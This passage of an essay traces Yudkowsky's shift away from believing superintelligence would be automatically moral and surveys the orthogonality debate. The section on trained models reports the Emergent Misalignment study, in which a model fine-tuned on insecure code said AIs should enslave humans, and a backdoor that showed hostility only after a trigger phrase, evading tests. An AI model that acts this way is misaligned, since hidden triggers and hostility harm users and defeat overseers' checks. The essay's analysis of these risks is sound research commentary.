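*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* contains a more careful diagnosis. AI researchers can easily picture a newspaper headline announcing that a rival has beaten them, and company founders know they can run out of money. Yudkowsky suspected that a mistake of their own, followed by "six billion thuds", wasn't real to them in the same way. He admitted it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, and his main evidence was that he used to talk as they did. His diagnosis may well fit some of them, but it doesn't fit someone like Shane Legg, who took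 the danger seriously and still thought it mattered who finished first.

A commenter called Yvain turned the dispute into a question about timing. Yvain assumed that an AI built by Yudkowsky, even with an incomplete theory, would be more likely to be friendly than one built by somebody who had never considered the matter. If so, Yvain reasoned, Yudkowsky should continue his research only while he could still win the race to build an AI. Since Yudkowsky seemed to have no plans to stop, Yvain inferred that he had a very low opinion of his competitors.

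Yudkowsky did have a low opinion of other would-be builders. He had already told Legg that he had worked out a handful of basic problems, which looked to him like "automatic killers", and that the others wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He added that he knew "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", but thought he could still learn from their example. This caution was sensible, because he had so often overreacted to other people's mistakes. But if he was right about the basic problems, his rivals' haste was a reason for him to be careful, whatever he thought of their intelligence.

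### How much should an old error count?

A commenter called Cormac asked how much Yudkowsky's "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking. Cormac also found it odd that someone so open about his failures wrote as if he had never had to admit one.

A reader called Ben had made a similar point in a comment on the essay about Atkins. He asked whether Yudkowsky could vividly remember feeling absolutely right in his youth, and suspected that he couldn't, since Yudkowsky wrote about himself in the third person. Ben thought Yudkowsky should accept that he, and "not some strange entity distant in time and intellect", had made these mistakes. Otherwise, Ben argued, Yudkowsky would probably be overconfident about whatever seemed obvious to him now.

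Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure he had ever felt that way. He thought he had adopted an attitude of scientific modesty and then quietly treated his conclusions as proven. He concluded that he shouldn't congratulate himself on humility unless he had real doubts and was making plans in case they proved correct. He also said that people should be able to claim they had changed, but only after meeting a standard that required real work.

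The mailing-list archive supports this description. In the 1990s Yudkowsky often attached percentages to his claims, but in 1998 he wrote that even large changes in those percentages would hardly affect his dedication to the Singularity.

Another reader proposed a test for people who say that their mistakes turned out for the best. Suppose Fred works as a lawyer for five years and says throughout that he is happy with his choice. He then moves to a company, calls law a mistake, and says he is happy with how things have turned out. His satisfaction is weak evidence that things turned out well, because he was satisfied before. The reader asked whether Eliezer1999 would also have said he was better off than Eliezer1996, with plenty of reasons.

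On 31 August 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that he had "changed philosophies quite a bit over the last three years", but that he still had contempt for childhood fantasies of omnipotence. He complained about list members who expected nanotechnology to give them a Mercedes and never asked what else it would do. He seems to have thought that he had outgrown some errors and could see others clearly in the people around him, but he was still defending a design that he later believed would have killed everyone. His similar confidence in 2008 was therefore weak evidence that he had got it right by then.

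Some invented numbers show how a reader might answer Cormac. Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that Yudkowsky is a good judge of large questions, who gets 80% of them right, and a 40% chance that he is a poor judge, who gets 30% right. You should expect his next large claim to be true with this probability:

(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 60%

You then learn about his error of 1997. A good judge gets 20% of such questions wrong and a poor judge gets 70% wrong, so the chance that he is a good judge falls:

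(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ [(0.6 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.7)] = 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 30%

The chance that his next claim is true falls as well:

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.3) = 45%

One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that rejecting an old opinion is different from rejecting the method that produced it. If you think there is an even chance that his methods have changed so much that the old error is no evidence about the new ones, your estimate should be halfway between 45% and 60%, or 52.5%. The essays describe his new methods, but to judge how well they work, a reader would need to see how his later predictions turned out. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* later examined this, among other things.

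The calculation applies only to claims that a reader accepts on Yudkowsky's authority. Anyone can check the argument that a capable planner with the wrong utility function will do harm, and his 1997 error doesn't make it less sound.

Yudkowsky himself sometimes used his history as an argument. Phil Goetz, another commenter, objected that Yudkowsky's plan to build an AI around what humanity would want on reflection abandoned the possibility of an objective morality. Goetz argued that if there is one, the plan would preserve any moral flaws people have now. Yudkowsky answered that Goetz was "still pursuing a mysterious essence of rightness". Goetz complained that Yudkowsky had missed his point, which was that human morality might have evolved in ways that are good without anyone understanding how. Perhaps Goetz was making a mistake Yudkowsky himself had once made, as Yudkowsky thought, but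 saying so didn't show that Goetz was wrong.

### The essays and the archive

Yudkowsky wrote the essays from memory, and he admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is unsure of the order of events. Readers can check some of his claims against the archive.

| Claim in the essays | Documents of the time | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| In 1996 he refused to define intelligence | Yudkowsky, 3 December 1996, offers a "technical definition" of smartness | No, unless he meant a mathematical definition |
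| He expected a superintelligence to be moral because he saw ethics as a product of intelligence | Yudkowsky, 4 December 1996, treats smartness and ethics as separate subjects | Partly |
| A debate about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998 first showed him that all intelligent life from Earth was at risk | Yudkowsky, 8 December 1996, warns that a superintelligence might destroy humanity; Yudkowsky, 5 January 1999, and Yudkowsky, 29 August 1999, argue about nanotechnology much as he remembers | The arguments match, but the date probably doesn't |
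| In 2000 he began to ask what morality an AI should have if it found none | Yudkowsky, 6 December 1998, already sees a problem; his message of 14 September 2000 announces a new design | Yes for the design, no for the first doubt |
| In 2001 he hadn't admitted any important mistake | On 6 November 2000 he admits having been "somewhat cavalier"; Yudkowsky, June 2001, treats an AI's benevolence as an open question | Partly; the essay is too harsh |

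Yudkowsky's 1996 definition of smartness was fairly ambitious. He said the difference between what a mind finds obvious and what it finds obvious only in retrospect was like the difference between P and NP, two classes of problem in computer science. The next day he added that the SAT measured one component of smartness.

Yudkowsky separated smartness from ethics on 4 December, so his path to the belief was less simple than the one he describes in the essays. In 2008 a reader called Valter asked why he had thought there was only one meaning of life, valid for everyone. Yudkowsky replied that right actions had seemed to him to have an indescribable rightness, which he took to be a fact like any other. He added that philosophers who wrote mysteriously about consciousness had made the mistake look respectable. The feeling may have come first, but his reply leaves out an argument he had given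 in 1996, based on the idea of a goal that justifies itself.

His childhood may also explain less than he thought. Another reader said that he had arrived at the same theory of morality independently, and remembered making one of the same arguments to a roommate in 1994. He admired Yudkowsky when he found his website in 2001. He later gave up the theory for a different reason, arguing that nobody can program a search for objective morality without first specifying what would count as finding it. One similar case doesn't show that Yudkowsky was wrong about his own motives, but people could evidently reach the belief without having his parents.

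The message of 8 December 1996 is the most surprising. A list member had suggested permanently fixing certain values in a new superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied in capital letters that this thinking was the greatest known danger to humanity. He thought nuclear war wasn't worth mentioning in comparison, and that grey goo "might leave some survivors". He expected the machine to fight the goal people had forced on it, to win, and perhaps to wipe out humanity. On 28 December, when someone else asked for moral codes that only a machine's creators could override, Yudkowsky quoted one of his earlier replies.

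The message doesn't quite contradict his memory of the nanotechnology debate. If grey goo left survivors, or if a mad superintelligence outlived the people it killed, some intelligent life from Earth would still exist. The message also fits well with what he told a commenter in 2008, that he had never thought nuclear weapons were likely to kill everyone. But it is hard to reconcile with his statement in *Raised in Technophilia* that he had once thought only individual lives were at stake, if he still believed that in 1997.

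The message also conflicts with his claim that until 2000 he saw no "hint of danger" in any movement towards superintelligence. He did see a danger, which he thought came from attempts to make the machine safe. This helps to explain why he resisted Bostrom for so long, since Bostrom's proposal to give a superintelligence respect for human rights was a version of what Yudkowsky feared most.

The essays are more accurate about 2000. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky wrote that he first admitted there was a problem at twenty. His message of 14 September 2000, three days after his twenty-first birthday, describes the new design as a change he had already made. But he had raised the question earlier, in the exchange preserved in his message of December 1998, where he wrote that if superintelligences weren't bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem". Bostrom, whom the essay about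 Atkins doesn't mention, replied that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and that he didn't see why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence.

The date of the final break is harder to check. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* puts it in late 2002. A reader who had followed the work thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier, and remembered intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared in late 2000 or early 2001. That memory was also imperfect, since version 1.0 appeared in June 2001. Yudkowsky places the break after Emil Gilliam's question about his paper on intelligence, a draft of which was circulating by April 2002. If he has the order right, the reader's date is too early. Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky's message of 9 December 2002 about enhancing human intelligence, but couldn't tell whether he wrote it before or after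 he changed his mind.

### What research on conversion adds

Sociologists who study religious conversion have reasons to be wary of stories like this one. In *The Convert as a Social Type* (1983), David Snow and Richard Machalek described four features of the way converts talk:

- they reconstruct their past to fit their new outlook;
- they use one scheme to explain most of what happens to them and to other people;
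- they resist comparisons between their new belief and other beliefs;
- they take on the role of convert in every part of their lives.

Snow had studied American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. In a 1984 review, Snow and Machalek argued that converts' stories are better evidence of their present outlook than of what caused them to convert. James Beckford had found something similar among Jehovah's Witnesses in *Accounting for Conversion* (1978). The Witnesses said they had achieved understanding gradually, which is how their organisation taught that conversion should happen.

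Yudkowsky fits part of this description. He explains his past in terms of biases and methods of reasoning, such as the affective death spiral, that he had written about on the blog for almost two years. Unlike Beckford's Witnesses, he had largely worked out this way of talking himself. But he doesn't resist comparisons, and likens what he should have done in 2001 to an adult believer rethinking everything after noticing that God doesn't exist. He didn't take on a new role either, since he stayed at the same Institute and kept working on superintelligence. He also told Ben that people recreate a memory each time they recall it, which is close to Snow and Machalek's reason for caution.

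If Yudkowsky had reconstructed his past, we would expect him to exaggerate how foolish he had been and how sharply he changed his mind. Several of the mismatches between his account and the documents fit this pattern. In 1996 he defined his terms and worried about a murderous superintelligence, and by November 2000 he had admitted part of his mistake. But dating the nanotechnology debate a year or two early looks like ordinary forgetting, and leaving out Bostrom makes Yudkowsky look more original.

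Yudkowsky's messages prove that he held the old belief, and they record several of the steps by which he gave it up, so the research doesn't show that he invented the story. The research also has no bearing on whether his new view is true, because people can give a distorted account of how they came to a true belief. It gives most reason to doubt his account of private turning points, such as the thought of Atkins's wish to live or the unfinished science fiction story, because only he could report them and he did so years later.

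In a comment on *Raised in Technophilia*, Brian Jaress wrote that he had always taken it for granted that some technologies were good and others bad, and had never thought of technology as a single thing to be for or against. He wondered whether someone who discovered this in a flash of insight as an adult would apply it differently, and thought this might be why he agreed with Yudkowsky's principles but not his conclusions. In 1999 Yudkowsky would have accepted almost any superintelligence, and by 2008 he wanted a mathematical proof before anyone switched one on. The stakes may justify so strict a standard, but Yudkowsky knew that he tended to overcorrect, so he had reason to check whether he had done it again.

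## 2008 to 2026: the dispute over whether greater intelligence brings better values

In 1999 Bostrom had told Yudkowsky that better planning gives a machine no reason to change what it ultimately wants. He later generalized this into the orthogonality thesis, which is now the usual answer to anyone who holds Yudkowsky's old belief. The thesis, as Bostrom (2012) states it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

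By intelligence, Bostrom roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph. If the thesis is correct, almost every point on the graph represents a possible mind, including a superintelligence that only wants to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

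The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, a point that people on both sides tend to forget. It doesn't imply that strange goals are likely, or that programmers could easily give a superintelligence the goal they want. Someone can accept the thesis and still expect every real superintelligence to be kind, as long as they expect this because of how people will build the machines.

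### Moral truth and the orthogonality thesis

Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. If he was right, no discovery about morality could give a machine a new motive by itself, and the thesis has strong support. But Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and he gives three ways this might happen:

1. A machine's moral beliefs might motivate it, but its other desires might be strong enough to override them.
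2. A machine might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it.
3. A machine might have nothing like human beliefs and desires, and still steer the world very effectively, as an optimization process does.

Bostrom makes the same allowance for moral realism. Even if objective moral facts exist, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it needs to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational, and Bostrom is willing to grant this, because the man could still be excellent at planning.

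Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, and a moral realist may fairly object that this protects his thesis. But his definition covers the abilities that would make a machine dangerous. People have reason to worry about the goals of a machine that can outplan everyone alive, whether or not philosophers would call it fully rational.

Bostrom also considers when an agent would deliberately change its final goals. Usually it has a reason not to, as he had argued in 1999. But it might change them so that others will trust it to keep an agreement, or because it already wants to become more compassionate. It might also drop a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and hardly ever matters. In each case the agent is serving goals it already has. In 1998, Yudkowsky had instead expected a superintelligence to abandon its goals after finding that they were false.

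### What a critic would have to deny

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, defends a more cautious version of the thesis. He admits that it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to intelligence itself, such as being much less efficient. He excludes these, along with goals so complicated that merely checking them would cripple the machine. He also leaves moral realism aside, because philosophers disagree about what it means and he wants to know what people could program.

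He argues by spelling out what someone who rejects the thesis must believe. Suppose there is a goal, G, that no superintelligence could have. Then a society that badly wanted to build an efficient machine with goal G would have to fail, even with a million years and enormous resources. Neither training nor evolution could produce such a machine.

Armstrong's best argument resembles the case of the paperclip machine with an adviser. Suppose an AI of human ability with goal G can consult an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. The AI can ask about each possible action and pick the best one for G, so the combined system acts as a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis therefore has to say that nobody could build an Oracle. One weakness is that the AI might never think of the best action to ask about, but it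 could ask for suggestions, and an Oracle that can predict the results of any plan could probably help find a good one.

Armstrong also shows how much the old belief's appeal depends on its wording. The claim that all rational beings would end up with the same morality sounds plausible, but it sounds absurd when reworded to say that all very efficient algorithms would end up doing the same task. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

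Machines that don't keep the goals people give them won't necessarily converge on better ones. Armstrong points out that accidents and faulty programming might leave them with a much wider range of goals than their makers intended. In his 1998 argument about self-rewriting AIs, Yudkowsky expected faulty rewrites to remove arbitrary goals but didn't consider that they might add new ones.

Armstrong concedes that his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines that people could build, but he thinks they make it much more likely to be true. He says the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

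The economist Bryan Caplan thought this warning was too weak to justify alarm. In March 2016 he answered a challenge from Yudkowsky, who had listed four statements about dangerous AI and asked which Caplan denied. The first was the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky expanded to include the claims that AIs are not "automatically nice" and that moral internalism is false. Caplan agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice, but pointed out that no creature is, certainly not humans. He wanted Yudkowsky to say that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found this plausible, but only because he thought governments would build such AIs on purpose.

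Caplan is right about the logic. The thesis removes a reason to feel safe, but showing that people are in danger requires evidence about how real machines will turn out. Some of his readers tried to supply that evidence. One, roystgnr, replied that every large program ever written has contained bugs. Another, Swami, argued that humans are fairly nice to one another because they depend on one another, and that a superintelligence might not depend on anyone.

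### If Kant was right

The philosopher David Chalmers considered the view that greater intelligence brings better values in *The Singularity*, his 2010 survey and one of the first papers on the intelligence explosion in a major philosophy journal. According to a reader's summary, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, most of his proposals for controlling an AI assume, with Hume, that values are independent of intelligence. But Immanuel Kant held that being rational requires acting morally. For example, he thought you can't consistently want everyone to borrow money with promises they don't mean to keep, because such promises rely on other people's trust, which would disappear if everyone made them.

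If Kant was right, a more rational machine would have better values, so people would be less able to choose a superintelligence's values but would also have less need to. This is a respectable form of Yudkowsky's old belief, and it explains why a mind that knew what was right would do it, which his version did not. Chalmers doesn't rely on Kant being right, and he recommends building appropriate values into machines and running the first ones inside virtual worlds.

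Alan Gewirth made a later argument in the same tradition in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Any agent needs freedom and some well-being in order to act. Gewirth argued that it must therefore claim a right to them, and that because it claims this right simply as an agent, it must grant the same right to every other agent. According to Armstrong, András Kornai proposed in 2013 that Gewirth's principle was a worthwhile starting point for research on the morality of AI. The step from needing something to claiming a right to it is doubtful. A machine may need electricity and act to secure it without thinking that anybody owes it electricity, in which case it has made no claim that it must extend to others.

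### Petersen's paperclip machine

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to reach a similar conclusion from premises he thinks Bostrom accepts. He starts with a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. The instruction doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at once. It also doesn't specify whether paperclips still count if the machine has turned all the paper into them. The makers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine has to learn what its own goal is.

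This leads to a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its final goal for a reason, it must be judging the goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. But people do seem to learn what they ultimately want, as Scrooge does in Dickens's story. Petersen's solution is that they look for coherence, meaning a set of goals and beliefs that fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. He then argues as follows:

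1. A coherent agent's plans must fit with what it will want later. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines Hortense, who has the same indifference as Parfit's man. To save money on anaesthetic, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that she will cancel it when the day comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. She is at war with herself.
2. A program can copy, split or rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between its later selves and its descendants. What connects them is that they carry on the same goals.
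3. The machine is itself a successor of the people who made it. Their goals therefore help to determine its own, and it can see that they wanted paperclips for holding paper.
4. The lines between its makers' goals and everyone else's are no sharper. The machine must therefore seek coherence among everybody's goals, and Petersen thinks that doing this plausibly just *is* ethical reasoning.

The first step is a reasonable criticism of Bostrom's use of Parfit's example, though it doesn't affect a machine that wants paperclips whatever the day. The third step is the weakest. A machine has a practical reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will decide whether those goals succeed, but it has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. People, for example, use contraception even when they know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants.

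A commenter on the summary of Chalmers's article had suggested a similar idea, in which a confused paperclip machine works out that its creator wanted a profit, and then asks why. Another commenter answered that the fact that earlier agents helped cause you to exist is no reason to care about what they cared about. Petersen can reply that his machine is different because it doesn't yet know what it wants, so it needs evidence. This is true, but its design will determine what it treats as evidence. In 2001 Yudkowsky had tried to build this habit of consulting the programmers' intentions into an AI, and he didn't expect an AI to develop the habit unless it was built in.

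Coherence also doesn't determine how much weight the machine should give each person's goals. The machine could remove every conflict by giving other people's goals no weight. Petersen himself mentions that Allan Gibbard objected to an earlier Kantian argument on the grounds that a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent.

Petersen concedes that if programmers could define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing to learn, and "we would still be in serious trouble." Because his conclusion depends on several plausible claims all being true, he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

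Suppose that this figure is right, and that otherwise a superintelligence will be good only if safety research succeeds, which has an invented chance of 50%:

- Without the research: 30%
- With the research: 30% + (70% × 50%) = 65%

The research adds 35 percentage points, compared with 50 if there were no chance that Petersen was right. His argument might therefore justify spending somewhat less on safety, as he suggests, but it gives no reason to stop. Petersen also thinks people should proceed very carefully.

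### Three claims that people run together

Much of this dispute is easier to follow if we separate three claims:

1. Moral truths exist, whatever anyone wants.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. It would act on them.

The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third. There may be a correct answer to how much tax a company owes, even if the records are too poor for anyone to work it out. A skilled accountant who knows the answer may use it to help the company pay less.

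| | Do moral truths exist? | Would a superintelligence know them? | Would it act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 1999 | He assumed so | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky since 2008 | Yes, but they don't compel every mind | It could | Only if its design made it |
| Bostrom | His thesis doesn't depend on it | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Armstrong | Sets the question aside | Sets the question aside | Intelligence is no guarantee |
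| Chalmers | Leaves it open | Yes, if Kant was right | Yes, if Kant was right |
| Petersen | He needs only coherence among goals | It would be very good at finding this | About a 30% chance that it automatically would |
| Carlsmith | Doubts it | It would know what people mean by "good" | Not through intelligence alone |

Even if all three claims are true, people wouldn't necessarily be safe. A 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog describes as "illicitly anthropocentric" the optimistic view that superintelligences which converged on the correct values would surely be friendly to us. They might discover a higher purpose in which humans don't matter and reluctantly set us aside, even if people had designed them to be friendly.

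Yudkowsky had accepted the same possibility in 1998, when he stopped assuming that ethical Powers would leave humans alive. A realist can answer that a morality that requires exterminating people can't be correct. But that answer relies on human judgement to test the machine's conclusions, which the young Yudkowsky had refused to do.

Someone who hopes that intelligence alone will protect us therefore needs four claims. Suppose she gives the first a probability of 70%, the second 80% if the first is true, the third 40% if the first two are true, and the claim that moral truth favours humans 70% if all the others are true:

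0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 16%

She thinks three of the four are likely, but the chance that all four hold is low. People might still succeed in making a superintelligence good by other means, so its chance of being good could be higher than 16%.

One of Caplan's commenters, mjgeddes, used the same method to argue for the other side. He gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements even odds and concluded that there was only about a 6% chance of a problem. But a superintelligence could be dangerous even if some of the statements were false. For example, the second statement was that AIs with many different goals would seek resources and resist interference. Even if that were not true in general, a government could still build a harmful AI. mjgeddes doubted the orthogonality thesis because he thought a fully general intelligence might have to contain conscious parts, which would reflect on morality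 and take over the rest. In 1997 Yudkowsky had also suspected that consciousness and morality were connected.

### How far should trust go?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the outlook that Yudkowsky adopted after giving up his belief, which Carlsmith calls "deep atheism". Deep atheists, like ordinary ones, don't think that a good God made the world, but they also don't trust nature, tradition or intelligence to be good. On this view, intelligence can help you learn facts and notice that your values conflict, but it can't give you your first value.

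Carlsmith sorts moral realists by what effects they expect moral truth to have. Some think it has no effect on the natural world. If so, people's moral intuitions come from nature alone, and people have no better reason to trust them than a paperclip machine has to trust its preference for paperclips. Others think that reason puts minds in touch with moral truth. They predict that aliens and AIs will agree with us about morality, as they presumably will about mathematics, once everyone is intelligent enough. Some realists also expect this agreement from AIs, but add that an AI might know what is right and not care. Carlsmith finds this position hard to distinguish from Yudkowsky's.

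He doesn't conclude that people should distrust everything. If you know nothing about a process, you have no reason to expect it to be good, but you can often learn about it quickly. People can reasonably trust parents, teachers and institutions with a good record. Checking everything yourself takes effort, and is worthwhile only if you are likely to improve on the answer you were given. Similarly, evidence about a particular machine could justify trusting it, but its intelligence alone could not.

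In his next essay, Carlsmith worries about too much distrust. If you can rely only on your own values, the only safe world can seem to be one controlled by someone who shares them. He discusses "Meditations on Moloch", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander fears that competition will destroy everything people care about, and wants to put a "Gardener" in charge of the whole universe. Such a ruler has a lot in common with the AI that people like Alexander and Yudkowsky fear.

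Carlsmith thinks political traditions such as individual rights and checks and balances contain lessons about power that are easy to miss if you imagine the world as a contest between utility functions. He also thinks the claim that nearly all intelligent agents will seek power in dangerous ways is one of the weaker parts of the case for AI risk, although he still finds the risk disturbingly large.

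### What trained models show

In 1999 nobody had a machine that could test these ideas, but by the 2020s researchers could train a capable language model on something narrow and see what else changed. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in *Emergent Misalignment* in 2025. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with security flaws. The answers didn't mention the flaws, and none of the examples discussed morality.

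The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In January 2026, the researchers reported in *Nature* that some models gave such answers in as many as half of cases.

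Betley and colleagues also ran several comparisons:

- Training on secure code didn't produce the effect.
- Training on the same insecure code didn't produce it either if the user had asked for the flaws for a class on computer security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough. What seems to have mattered was that the model was secretly harming the person it was supposed to help.
- When the training examples contained insecure code only after a particular trigger phrase, the model became hostile only when the phrase appeared. Someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

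Supporters of the orthogonality thesis can cite this experiment because the model's intelligence didn't protect its values. It had learned a great deal about ethics from human writing, but training on a few thousand examples of bad code still made it behave badly. The effect was also much weaker in GPT-4o mini, a smaller and less capable model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence made values more secure. But the experiment is an imperfect test of the thesis, because most of the altered model's answers were still harmless and the model was not superintelligent.

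People who think that values tend to cohere can cite it too. Training on insecure code made the model dishonest in one area, and it became hostile in others, as if it had adopted a whole character. If its values were independent, the training should have affected only its code. Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI supported this view by identifying patterns of activity inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic persona". They also found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage.

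Yudkowsky welcomed Betley's result. He wrote on X that he hadn't predicted it and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things were becoming tangled up together inside the model. If so, training a model to be good in some ways may make it good in others. This gives some hope that people can teach values to a machine, but it doesn't support his 1997 belief, since the same connections made the model behave badly in other ways when its training was bad.

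### Handing over decisions

In November 2026 AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever let superintelligent machines make their most important decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, thought humanity would hand over authority to such systems and in many cases should. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said elsewhere that people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

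Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought automation might have to slow down or stop in some cases, for example if AIs were building their successors without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

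People who favour handing over decisions to AI today need not share Yudkowsky's old belief that intelligence automatically produces goodness. They usually have in mind an AI that its makers have trained and tested. Mills describes how they compare it to self-driving cars, which they say people should use more once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

Statistics can justify a good deal of trust. If a system makes 3,000 independent decisions without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that it makes fewer than about one such error in every 1,000 decisions. But this holds only if its future decisions resemble the ones in the test. The model with the trigger phrase could have passed any number of tests that didn't include the phrase. Mistakes about what a society should aim for are also much harder to count than car crashes.

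Others expect a handover to AI without thinking it desirable. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that many people in the industry accept the replacement of human authority because they think it is inevitable (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI company who didn't want a benevolent AI to rule humanity but saw extinction as the only other likely outcome. Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026) discusses how people can keep control of their institutions as AI becomes more capable.

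Amodei's own objection to such a future doesn't depend on how the AI would behave. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. A person could therefore accept that moral truths exist and that a superintelligence would know and act on them, and still refuse to let it rule. Yudkowsky's thinking in 1999 couldn't accommodate this objection, because he saw the Singularity's deepest questions as engineering questions.

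Some critics doubted that the companies' plans matched these principles. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, extended the criticism to the other companies. He thought most of them knew that a handover was a bad solution but had no better one. The only plan he knew of that avoided a handover and wasn't at least as likely to fail was not to build superintelligent AI.

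## What the change of mind shows about the origins of concern over AI

People who disagree about AI also draw different conclusions from Yudkowsky's change of mind. There are four main ones:

1. Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence and argument forced him to see the danger, so a dislike of technology can't explain his fear.
2. He was confident and wrong in the 1990s, so people should put less trust in his later forecasts.
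3. He stopped believing that superintelligence would be good, but kept the rest of a story in which one event decides the future of humanity.
4. Other people had the same worry earlier, so his change of mind doesn't explain where it came from.

All four could be true together, at least in part.

### An enthusiast who changed his mind

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they are technophobes in *Are you anti-technology?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They support nuclear energy, cryonics, the enhancement of human intelligence, and medical trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. They even approve of London burning coal to industrialise, though the smoke gave people lung cancer. They make an exception for superintelligence because they think an inventor may risk his own life, or the lives of customers who understand the danger, but not the human species.

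Yudkowsky held most of these views before he feared AI. He sided with the engineers at age nine, put enhancing human intelligence first in 1996 and recommended cryonics in 1997. He still liked nearly all other technology after he turned against AI, so a dislike of technology does not easily explain the change.

Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology before he feared AI. He warned of grey goo in 1996, and in 1999 he gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving. He was therefore already pessimistic about the future when, between 2000 and 2002, he changed his mind about which technology he expected to kill everyone.

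Bostrom, Fabulich and den Otter gave him good arguments in early 1999 and he kept his plan, so argument alone does not explain his change of mind. By his own account, he began to change his mind in 2000, when he thought about what a friend who was funding the project would want. The new conclusion also partly suited his inclinations. He lost the comforting belief that a superintelligence would put everything right, but he kept his life's work, because somebody now had to design the machine's goals. He might have resisted longer if the conclusion had left him with nothing to do.

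Yudkowsky has argued against drawing conclusions about AI from people's motives. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan called the Singularity an escapist fantasy and asked him why that was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to forecast facts by "psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whether or not an AI can make itself more intelligent, so their escapism is hardly evidence either way. He said that the way to find out whether there are goblins in your closet is to look. He also listed conditions that would have made his institute's work unnecessary, including that all sufficiently advanced AIs are inevitably nice.

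This is a good reply, but if wanting the Singularity is poor evidence that it won't happen, then his admirers can't treat his reluctance to believe in the danger as good evidence that the danger is real.

### How far to trust his forecasts

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that humanity would almost certainly fail to survive AI and should at least "die with dignity", by which he meant improving its chances as much as it could. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who put the risk of such a catastrophe this century at a few per cent, thought that Yudkowsky's confidence frightened many readers more than his arguments did. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, written that June, Garfinkel advised people to read Yudkowsky's arguments but to give his estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about AI for a long time.

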